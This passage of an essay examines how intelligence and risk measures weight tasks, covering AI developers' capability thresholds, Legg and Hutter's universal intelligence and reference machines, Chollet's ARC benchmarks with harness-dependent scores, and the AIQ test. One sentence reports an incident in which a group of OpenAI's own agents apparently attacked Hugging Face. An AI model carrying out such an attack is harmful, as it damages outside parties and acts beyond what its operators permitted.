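AI developers have mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead. These work as coarse risk weightings, because the developer decides which capabilities could lead to severe harm and ignores the rest. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either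 immediate or irreversible. All other capabilities have zero weight in this framework, though OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company handles persuasion, for example, through other rules.

Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the blog AI Lab Watch, gives the High threshold for self-improvement as roughly the benefit of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer. One of the three areas is thus devoted to AI research, which counts for little when tasks are weighted by wages.

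In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level.

Anthropic also uses capability thresholds. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In the formula, significant help to such attackers adds to expected harm whether or not the model has crossed a threshold.

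The main weakness of capability thresholds as a weighting is that, like the pass marks in the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, they give no credit for progress in between. They also leave out much of the formula, including how many people would attempt an attack, so they cannot show how far a safeguard reduces the risk. OpenAI uses threat models to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, but it does this separately from the threshold. However, thresholds need much less information than a full risk model, and a developer can act on them without settling whether the expected harm is $10 million or $100 million.

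### Objections and replies

One objection is that weighting tasks by risk leaves out threats that nobody has thought of. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticises OpenAI's framework for covering only specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, accept that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is still useful for comparing safeguards, and can justify holding a system back if it is high enough, but a low one does not justify releasing the system.

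In December 2025, Murray and colleagues replied that truly novel attacks, such as those with an AI agent as the attacker, would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), a group of its own agents had probably carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the nine threat models has an attacker of this kind. The incident makes the reply less convincing, though one incident doesn't show that novel attacks account for much of the expected harm. A more systematic search for threats might help. One proposed method starts from a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and works out what harm each could lead to, though it can produce more scenarios than anyone could model.

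Another objection is that the probabilities are subjective. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but there are no records of the AI catastrophes that AI risk models are supposed to prevent. Rare disasters are especially hard to estimate. If an attack does $1 million of damage 999 times out of 1,000 and $10 billion the other time, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who thinks of a typical attack will say $1 million. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that cyber attacks can spread between connected systems, which is one way such extreme losses could occur.

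Supporters of risk modelling reply that explicit numbers at least show where people disagree. In the malware trial, the disagreement was about whether puzzles resemble real malware development. Researchers could investigate that with an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Some predictions can also be checked. One of the nine models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both steals and locks a victim's data. Security companies should be able to see such a rise, although it would be hard to tell how much of it AI had caused. And even when two risk models give different estimates of the total harm, both may show that the same safeguard would prevent the most. That helps in choosing between safeguards, but the decision to release a system depends on the total.

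The last objection is secrecy. A detailed threat model for a biological weapon would show an attacker which step to work on, so there is good reason not to publish it. Much of the data is also hidden, because criminals rarely describe their failures and companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, in which some readers get more detail than others. This would make publication less dangerous, but it weakens the defence of subjective probabilities, which relies on experts being able to see and dispute the numbers. The weights for the most dangerous threats, which are the largest, would be the ones that the fewest people could check.

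## Proposals between the universal and the human

Ability tests, wages and threat models all take their weights from human life. Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by program length alone, so nearly all the weight goes to tiny abstract environments that nobody would encounter. Several researchers have tried to keep a formal measure but draw its tasks from a world more like ours. Their proposals need a description of that world, and they differ in where in the measure they put it.

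### Program length with background knowledge

Legg and Hutter themselves suggest the smallest change, which is to measure complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. K(μ) then becomes K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it can consult the data D, which doesn't count toward its length. Suppose chess takes 1,000 bits to specify from scratch, but only 400 with Wikipedia's account of the rules. Its weight rises from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−400), while the weight of a game with arbitrary rules that nobody has written about stays the same.

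But a program can ignore D, so an environment that took 10 bits before still takes about 10 and has 2³⁹⁰ times the weight of chess. Adding Wikipedia reorders the complex environments but leaves most of the weight on the simple ones.

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a stronger version that can eliminate simple environments. Its "quasi-Solomonoff" distribution starts with a simplicity prior over whole universes and updates it as if someone had watched the universe follow D, a model of how the world behaves, for t steps. Suppose universe A has a 100-bit program but violates D immediately, B has a 300-bit program and always follows D, and C has a 320-bit program and follows D until just after step t. The update eliminates A despite its short program. B and C survive, and B has 2²⁰ times the weight of C.

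In the discussion of the post, its author recommended putting as much information about the universe as possible into D and keeping the reference machine as simple as possible. The author preferred the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for defining functions, because program lengths in a simple language should better match our intuitive sense of simplicity. The author also argued that the choice of machine matters less once D has ruled out most of the short programs.

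This is sensible because it puts our knowledge of the world openly in D instead of hiding it in the design of the machine. But someone still has to choose D and t. A model of physics would be less tied to one culture than Wikipedia, but it would give no special weight to chess or translation.

### Environments that contain other agents

*On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) objects that most reference machines give almost no probability to environments with other agents in them, and compares this to testing agents for life on Mars. It cites research in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantity and causes, but the children did much better on social tasks. A test without other agents may therefore miss much of what distinguishes human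 intelligence. In early trials, people scored about the same as fairly simple programs, which also suggested that the tests were missing something.

One could build a realistic social world by hand, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think this would give up on a definition free of human bias and would be useless far above the human level. The alternative is to let a formal process produce the other agents. There is a circularity, because the difficulty of a social task depends on how intelligent the other agents are, which is what the test was supposed to measure. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, describe the solution as turning the circle into a recursion:

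1. Draw an environment μ with room for m agents, giving it the weight 2^(−K(μ)). All agents have the same possible actions and observations, so none has a better body than the others.
2. Draw the m agents independently, giving each agent π the weight 2^(−K(π)). Most of them will be very simple.
3. Let them interact for a step. Each agent then dies with a probability d that depends on its average reward so far, R, which lies between −1 and 1. One suggested rule is d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small numbers.
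4. Replace each dead agent with a newly drawn one. With a small probability c, replace the environment as well.
5. Repeat. After i steps the agents have a new distribution, qᵢ, which favours those that earn high rewards among the others.

The *Darwin–Wallace distribution* of degree i gives an environment and its agents the weight 2^(−K(μ)) × qᵢ(π₁) × … × qᵢ(πₘ). Intelligence is then average performance across these populated environments. Despite its name, the process has no reproduction, inheritance or mutation. Environments change so that agents do well by adapting to one another rather than by specialising in one setting.

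The result of the recursion can depend heavily on where replacement agents come from. The 2011 paper allows them to come either from the current distribution of agents or from the original simplicity prior. Suppose that δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and that at the start 99% of the agents are simple and average a reward of 0, while 1% are clever and average 0.8. In each step, a simple agent dies with probability 0.06 and a clever one with probability 0.02. If replacements come from the current distribution and the average rewards stay the same, clever agents become the majority in about 120 steps. If replacements come from the original prior, 99% of them are simple, and the share of clever agents never rises above about 3%.

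Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that varying the settings i, m, c and d and the two reference machines gives infinitely many such measures, all uncomputable. They also observe that some single reference machine could produce roughly the same weights directly, but finding it would amount to defining the distribution again. The recursion is therefore a way of choosing a machine on biological grounds. The most important human choice is to treat success among other agents as the core of intelligence, which comes from a theory of how human intelligence evolved. For practical tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest populating each level with agents that have passed the previous one.

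### A distribution chosen for the system

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, leaves the choice of world open and makes the weights an explicit input. He also separates goals from environments, which Legg and Hutter combine. An agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* is, in outline,

Σ ν(μ) × γ(g) × (performance at goal g in environment μ), added up over all the pairs.

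Here ν weights each environment and γ weights each goal, and the evaluator judges each goal over a suitable timescale. The simplicity prior is one possible choice of ν. For a household robot, ν might put most of its weight on kitchens, and γ on cooking and cleaning. Goertzel wanted a definition that fits people and practical AI systems, which are somewhat general but specialised for particular environments and goals.

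With a narrow enough choice of ν and γ, though, almost any system gets a high score. A thermostat is perfect if ν contains only heated rooms and the only goal is to keep them at 20 degrees. Goertzel therefore adds a separate measure of how general a system is. That rules out the thermostat as a general intelligence, but it doesn't determine which ν and γ to use, and two systems' scores are comparable only if they are based on the same ν and γ. His definition works better as a template than as a rival weighting, since it could equally well use the occupations in GDPval or the abilities in CHC theory. Goertzel had already suggested one way to fill it in, the "Embodied Communication Prior" of *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), which is based on social interaction between agents with bodies and was meant to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism.

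A second version, which Goertzel restates in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), adjusts performance for the computation used. If this means simple division, a system that scores 0.6 using 10 units of computation counts as almost seven times as intelligent as one that scores 0.9 using 100. That measure might suit someone who pays for computing time, but it is an odd way to judge which system is more intelligent.

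### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet also makes the weights an input, but he argues for choosing human-relevant tasks. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fitness is general in that a very fit person can run, swim and climb, but nobody is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. He thinks human cognition is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They are almost completely unable to solve puzzles in four dimensions. Chollet concludes that "universal intelligence" makes no sense as a goal, and that human-relevant tasks are the only ones researchers can now meaningfully assess.

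The examples show that people would not rank highest on a universal scale. Legg and Hutter already allow for that, so this does not show that the scale is incoherent. Chollet's practical point is stronger, because a researcher who wants to build and test something has to start with tasks that people can understand.

His other main argument is that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Each task contributes, roughly,

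value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the contributions are averaged over the chosen tasks. The last three quantities are relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- *Priors* are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives while it learns.
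- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Suppose the shortest good program has 1,000 bits and 500 of them would still be missing, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Two systems start with 200 useful bits and reach the same skill. One learns from 300 bits of relevant information. The other is slower, needs some of the information repeated, and takes in 600 bits. The first scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.6), or about 0.63, before multiplying by value and skill.

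This formula treats Occam's razor very differently from Legg and Hutter's. If the shortest program for the training examples also handles the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is such a task, assuming that 2k is the shortest rule that fits, although Legg and Hutter use this question to illustrate what a measure should reward.

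Chollet defends the idea with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, and so does a longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one. If the next point, −0.1, is labeled "true", only the longer program gets it right. If it is labeled "false", only the short rule does. Which program does better on average depends on how often each case occurs, which depends on the weighting. The example therefore supports Chollet's formula only for someone who already thinks tasks with surprises matter most.

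Chollet acknowledges the human choices in his definition. He calls the values of the tasks a "subjective frame of reference", and for human-like intelligence he gives no value to tasks outside human experience. The designer also decides how much skill is enough. The formula measures program lengths, so it needs a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does, in addition to the human weighting of tasks that they hoped to avoid.

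### ARC

Nobody can compute this formula either, so Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its original version has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of a grid before and after some unstated change, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and the test-taker must make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to rely only on *Core Knowledge*, assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry that some developmental psychologists think people have from birth. Other animals share most of these assumptions, so they depend much less on culture than vocabulary does. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

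According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it suspects that developers have since trained models on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green, which is its colour in ARC, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. In Chollet's formula, such training would increase a system's priors and lower its score, but the benchmark has no way to adjust its scores for this.

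The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the goal. The score for each level is based on the number of actions a fairly efficient human needed, divided by the number the AI system took, and then squared. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

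The designers used program length to keep the games varied. They treated two games as probably too similar if one program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. But whether a game was eligible depended on human testing. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it only if at least two completed it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". So a game that no person can solve has zero weight, and the designers look for tasks that current AI systems fail. The score therefore measures the remaining gap between people and AI on selected tasks, which is the foundation's stated aim. It doesn't estimate how well AI systems do across all the tasks that people can learn.

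### One model, two scores

A model needs software, called a *harness*, to show it the game and pass on its moves. A harness can also manage the model's notes and memory. The foundation originally planned to publish official scores with no harness beyond a standard prompt, so that they would measure the model and not the ingenuity of whoever built the harness. On one game, a specially designed harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. The best official score at launch was 0.5%.

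In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses the same settings in its own products, and the settings give the model no information about the games.

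In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve its reasoning and condense long conversations. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
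|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

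The Standard harness is itself a tool, and it discards reasoning that Astra would keep in normal use, so we can't treat 62.7% as the model's own ability and the rest as the contribution of its tools. The human players could remember their thinking from one move earlier, so the adapter is closer to the human conditions in that respect. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models from different developers, because it gives them all the same interface.

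Chollet's formula could be used to decide which tools are fair. A harness would be part of the starting system, and would count against the system only to the extent that the harness contained information about the task. A guide to the games would count heavily, while a general method for condensing long conversations would hardly count at all. On that basis, 99.9% is the better measure of how well the whole system handled the games, though the formula would also account for any training on similar games, which neither score does.

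With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached this. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and is already considering what the next benchmark should test. If the next benchmark is to be hard for AI too, its designers will have to choose tasks that systems like Astra still fail, which will change the task weights again.

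## Whether the simplicity prior is free of human choice

Legg and Hutter's measure requires someone to choose a reference machine, and they concede that a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. They hoped to avoid using a human list of tasks, and they write that the measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". How much the choice of machine matters depends on how much it can change the tasks' weights.

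### The invariance theorem

A reference machine is a bit like a programming language. Something that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take a page in another. But every universal machine can imitate every other, given a suitable translating program, or *compiler*. Suppose machine U has a 20-bit compiler for machine V. If we give U those 20 bits followed by any program for V, it does what V would have done. Anything that V can describe in k bits, U can therefore describe in at most k + 20:

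K on U ≤ K on V + 20, for every object.

If V has a 30-bit compiler for U, an object's complexities on the two machines never differ by more than 30 bits. This is the *invariance theorem*. The constant depends on the two machines but not on the object.

For a file of a million bits, a difference of 20 or 30 bits hardly matters. But the constant in the theorem can be arbitrarily large, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes. Müller gives an extreme case in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If we toss a coin a million times and write down the results as a string, the string's complexity on an ordinary machine will almost certainly be about a million bits. We can then build a machine that prints this string when its program is the single digit 0, and that runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would when the first digit is 1. The new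 machine is still universal, and it reduces the string's complexity from about a million bits to one while adding at most one bit to the complexity of any other object.

Even a modest constant has a large effect on weights, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A change of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million (2²⁰). Suppose environments X and Y have complexities of 10 and 15 bits on one machine, so that X counts 32 times as much as Y. On another machine, where complexities differ from those on the first by at most 20 bits, they might be 25 and 12 bits. Y would then count 8,192 times as much as X, and an agent that is good at X and bad at Y could score lower than an agent with the opposite strengths.

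According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected the complexities assigned by "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small for the text of a novel. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's Υ. Two machines could therefore match as closely as Kolmogorov expected and still rank all of these environments differently by simplicity.

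### Why prediction is safer

Solomonoff's theory of prediction also needs a reference machine, but a bad choice does much less harm there. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that a predictor based on his theory makes at most a multiple of a computable sequence's complexity in mistakes when predicting that sequence. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. The data correct the starting probabilities. If a machine gives the true hypothesis a starting probability a million times too low compared with a rival's, 20 observations that are each twice as likely under the true hypothesis make up the difference, and the predictor receives those observations whatever it predicts.

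An agent's observations depend on what it does, and Leike and Hutter (who also helped invent Υ) use this to build a *dogmatic prior*. They start with any computable *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions, such as "always press the left button". They then add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the prior gives this environment nearly all the weight, an agent using the prior will follow the policy. Doing so never gives the agent evidence against the penalty, because its observations would be the same with or without it.

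In their construction, if the normal environments together have a hundredth of the weight of the threat, the agent expects less than 0.01 from disobeying. It therefore obeys for as long as the policy promises more than that. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior settles for an average of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. (It does escape if it cares only about the next reward, since a threat to later rewards cannot then deter it.)

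A bad choice of reference machine affects the score Υ even more than it affects the agent. The agent can revise its starting probabilities when it sees something unexpected, but the weights in Υ are fixed before the agent's first action. An error that a predictor would correct in 20 observations therefore stays in the score permanently.

### How the best agent can score near zero

Leike and Hutter show that a change of machine can turn the most intelligent agent into one of the least intelligent. Their argument is short:

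1. Take AIXI for the old machine, which by definition has the highest possible Υ on that machine, and find its first action. Suppose it is "left".
2. Define an environment in which going left first means no reward for ever, and any other first action means full reward for ever.
3. Give this environment 99% of the weight, and share the remaining 1% among all environments in their old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so this is still a universal prior.
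4. Work out the new scores. AIXI gets nothing from the first 99% and at most 0.01 from the rest. An agent that goes right gets at least 0.99.

The same steps work with any percentage above zero in place of 1%, so AIXI's score can be as close to zero as one likes.

A machine that produces such weights is easy to describe. If a program starts with seven zeros, the machine runs the rest as the old machine would, and if not, it runs the punishing environment. Only one random program in 128 starts with seven zeros, so the old environments share less than 1% of the weight. (This counts every program for an environment and not just the shortest, a version of the prior that Leike and Hutter treat as equivalent.)

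Conversely, they prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", a machine can be chosen so that the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum for that machine. The proof uses the dogmatic prior, which makes almost every departure from that policy a mistake.

If only the first m turns count, a single machine can give all policies the same score. For one turn and two buttons, the machine treats the first bit of each program as a switch, where 0 leaves the buttons alone and 1 swaps them. Every environment then has two equally weighted versions, so each button earns the same on average. For m turns, the machine needs m switches. This closely resembles the pairing Hibbard used to make all agents equal, except that here the weights come from program lengths.

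Leike and Hutter conclude that Υ is "entirely subjective". This follows only if every universal machine is an equally good choice. They proved that no general theorem can guarantee the same ranking for every choice of machine, but they have not shown that the ranking of real systems would differ between two ordinary programming languages.

### Why dominance does not help

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal* over the set of all computable environments, which means that no policy dominates another. If capable agents dominated weak ones, their order would be the same under any weights, and the choice of machine would matter less.

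A brilliant agent does not dominate one that always presses the left button. If their scores ever differ, there must be some history after which the brilliant agent first presses something else. We can define an environment that reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the next press is "left" and no reward forever otherwise. The left-presser scores higher there. Excluding complicated environments doesn't help much, because a finite-state machine can run this one.

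So any ranking over Legg and Hutter's set depends on the weights, and through them on the reference machine. One test that depends on neither is whether an agent's average shortfall from the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero in every computable environment. AIXI fails this test, but a similar agent with extra exploration passes. An agent can also pass by walking into a trap it can never leave, because the best it can still achieve there may be very little. The test also gives only a pass or a fail, which is not enough to rank agents.

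### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" without relying on taste. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for instance by counting its internal states and the symbols it uses. They report that the choice among natural machines makes little difference to how their simple learners rank, but they do not prove their expectation that simple machines will give similar results for highly capable agents. Their limit also applies only to Turing machines. The lambda calculus, which *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* prefers, has no states to count, so someone must first choose between the two notations.

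Another proposal is to limit the length of compilers. A machine would be acceptable only if it and some standard machine could each imitate the other with a short compiler. Leike and Hutter calculate upper bounds on these lengths for their rigged machines. The machine that makes all policies tie for 1,000 turns needs up to 1,000 bits to imitate the ordinary one, so a limit of 100 bits might well exclude it. The dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits if the normal environments have a hundredth of the threat's weight. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs a description of the favoured policy plus some overhead, which could be very long for a complicated policy but is short for "do nothing". A limit on compilers would therefore exclude the most elaborate rigging and could let the simplest through. The machine that punishes AIXI's first action is also hard to exclude, because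 its description only has to specify one action.

A strict enough limit might still exclude all of these, but the lengths have to be measured from some standard machine. As Leike and Hutter say, this just moves the choice to that machine. If the standard were Müller's machine with the million coin tosses built in, a limit of 100 bits would exclude every ordinary machine, because none can imitate it without a copy of the string.

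Müller tried to avoid having a standard by comparing every machine with every other. His rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. So perhaps unnatural machines are the ones hard to imitate. To make this precise, he imagined a random walk among machines. It starts at any universal machine, which receives random bits. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that other machine. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it began, those shares would measure how natural the machines are.

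Müller proved that no such shares exist. The proof uses an endless chain of universal machines, the first of which reads one bit, the second two bits, and so on. Each machine sends the walk back to an ordinary machine if all the bits it reads are zeros, and otherwise on to the next machine in the chain. The chances of moving on are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Their product is about 0.29, so a walk that enters at the start of the chain has about a 29% chance of never coming back.

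The walk does settle down on some restricted sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that if one set works, so does any set obtained by relabelling the outputs of all its machines according to a computable rule. The relabelled set can give the same string a different probability, and nothing makes either set the natural one. In his example, two physicists describe the same box of gas. One might record the particles' positions before their velocities, and the other might do the opposite, so their records could differ in complexity. Υ allows a similar choice, because K(μ) is the complexity of an environment's position in a list, and the list could be in a different order.

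Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, so they do not prove this wider conclusion. His argument for it is still strong, because any measure based on strings needs a code that connects the strings to the things they describe.

Requiring symmetry can remove some of the arbitrariness. If a set of machines includes, for each machine, another that swaps the zeros and ones in its output, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. Someone who chooses a small reference machine and requires symmetries like this makes far fewer choices than someone who divides the mind into ten domains. But the invariance theorem is too weak to show that the remaining choices don't affect how two particular agents rank.

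### From Occam's razor to a weighting

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, it would still be unclear why its weights should determine an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that the version of Occam's razor that Legg and Hutter rely on is as imprecise as Occam's own, because it does not explain what "simplicity" means. It also calls the razor's relevance to decision-making obscure. The first objection applies to the razor as people usually state it, but not to K, which is exact once the machine is fixed, although the imprecision then moves to the choice of machine. The second objection is harder to answer.

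Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence leaves several hypotheses open. An examiner who sets a task already knows which environment the agent is in, and has to decide how much credit the agent should get for doing well there. A doctor should usually suspect a common illness before a rare one, but that doesn't mean a correct diagnosis of the rare illness deserves less credit, and many people would say it deserves more.

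One could bridge the gap by treating an environment's weight as the chance that the agent will meet it. Υ would then be the reward an agent could expect in an environment drawn at random, a sensible thing to measure. But this works only if environments occur in those proportions, and the usual defences of the razor do not show that they do. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne's claim that it is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for truth". If he is right, simpler hypotheses are more probable, but it doesn't follow that each extra bit halves the probability. His principle also gives anyone who doubts it no reason to accept it.

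*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) finds serious difficulties in justifying the razor without circularity. Simple theories have succeeded in science, but expecting that success to continue seems to assume that the world will stay simple in the same way. The evidence also comes from theories that scientists have tested in our world, so it gives little information about the tiny abstract environments that have most of the weight in Υ.

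*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes a statistical defence of preferring simple rules that does not assume the truth is simple. If a learner considers only ten rules and one of them fits a hundred observations, the fit is unlikely to be luck. With billions of rules, some may fit by accident. It therefore makes sense to start with a short list of rules, even if the truth turns out not to be on it. However, this argument applies to any short list fixed in advance, so it does not favour the rules that happen to be short on a particular machine.

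### Bennett's alternative to simplicity

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) doubts that learners should prefer simple rules. He argues that a rule's simplicity depends on how it is written, while its success in new cases depends on what it does. He thinks a learner should instead choose the *weakest* rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities.

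For example, suppose a robot has only seen red traffic lights and has learned to stop at them. "Stop at lights" and "stop at red lights" both fit its experience. The first is shorter, but the second is weaker because it leaves open what to do at a green light. In a language with a single word for "red light", the two rules would be equally long, but each would still permit the same behavior as before.

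Bennett proves that if a vocabulary has a word for every possible fact, any rule can be written as a single word, so all rules are equally simple. Rules differ in complexity only when the vocabulary is limited. He also cites his earlier proofs that preferring weak rules is necessary and sufficient for the best chance of generalising, and experiments in which weak rules generalised at a rate 110% to 500% better than simple ones.

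He still has to explain why simple theories so often work. He argues that living things have limited vocabularies and benefit from being versatile, so natural selection favours short expressions for weak, widely useful rules. On his account, short rules tend to generalise well because of their weakness rather than their length.

If Bennett is right that preferring short hypotheses is not what makes a learner succeed, Υ has a problem that no choice of reference machine can fix. But his proofs assume that all the tasks a vocabulary can express are equally likely. He defends this assumption by arguing that the environment makes no value judgements and so favours no task. An even distribution is still a weighting, however, and this one depends on how finely the vocabulary divides the world. Counting ten shades of green as ten situations instead of one can change which of two rules is weaker.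 Bennett can avoid this by using a vocabulary that contains every fact, but no learner or examiner has one. His principle, like Occam's razor, is also advice to a learner, so using it for scoring would require a separate argument about how much each task should count.

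## What simplicity-weighted tests have found

Leike and Hutter's theorems about badly chosen reference machines do not show how Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, would behave on an ordinary machine with real programs. Researchers have built several tests that approximate Υ or borrow its main ideas.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating K by drawing programs at random. If coin tosses determine each bit of a program, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−10) and a 30-bit one with probability 2^(−30). Environments then appear roughly as often as their weights require, so an unweighted average of an agent's scores in the sampled environments estimates the weighted sum.

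Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight instructions, such as "move one cell to the right" and "add one to this cell". They added a ninth that writes a random symbol. Each turn of a test has three steps:

1. The tester writes the agent's latest action, and a record of its earlier ones, where the program can read them.
2. The program runs for up to 1,000 steps.
3. The first symbol it outputs becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second becomes the observation.

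The test excludes programs that run for too long or that lack a read or a write instruction. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random averages zero. An agent's average reward over the sample is its *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ.

Legg and Veness tested each agent on 10,000 samples, except the slowest, MC-AIXI. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

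1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action but ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of *Q-learning*, which learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also gives earlier actions some credit for a later reward.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that models the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

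This was the order they expected. In shorter trials the first five kept their order but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. A fixed trial length therefore favours some agents over others, as does the discounting that Legg and Hutter rejected.

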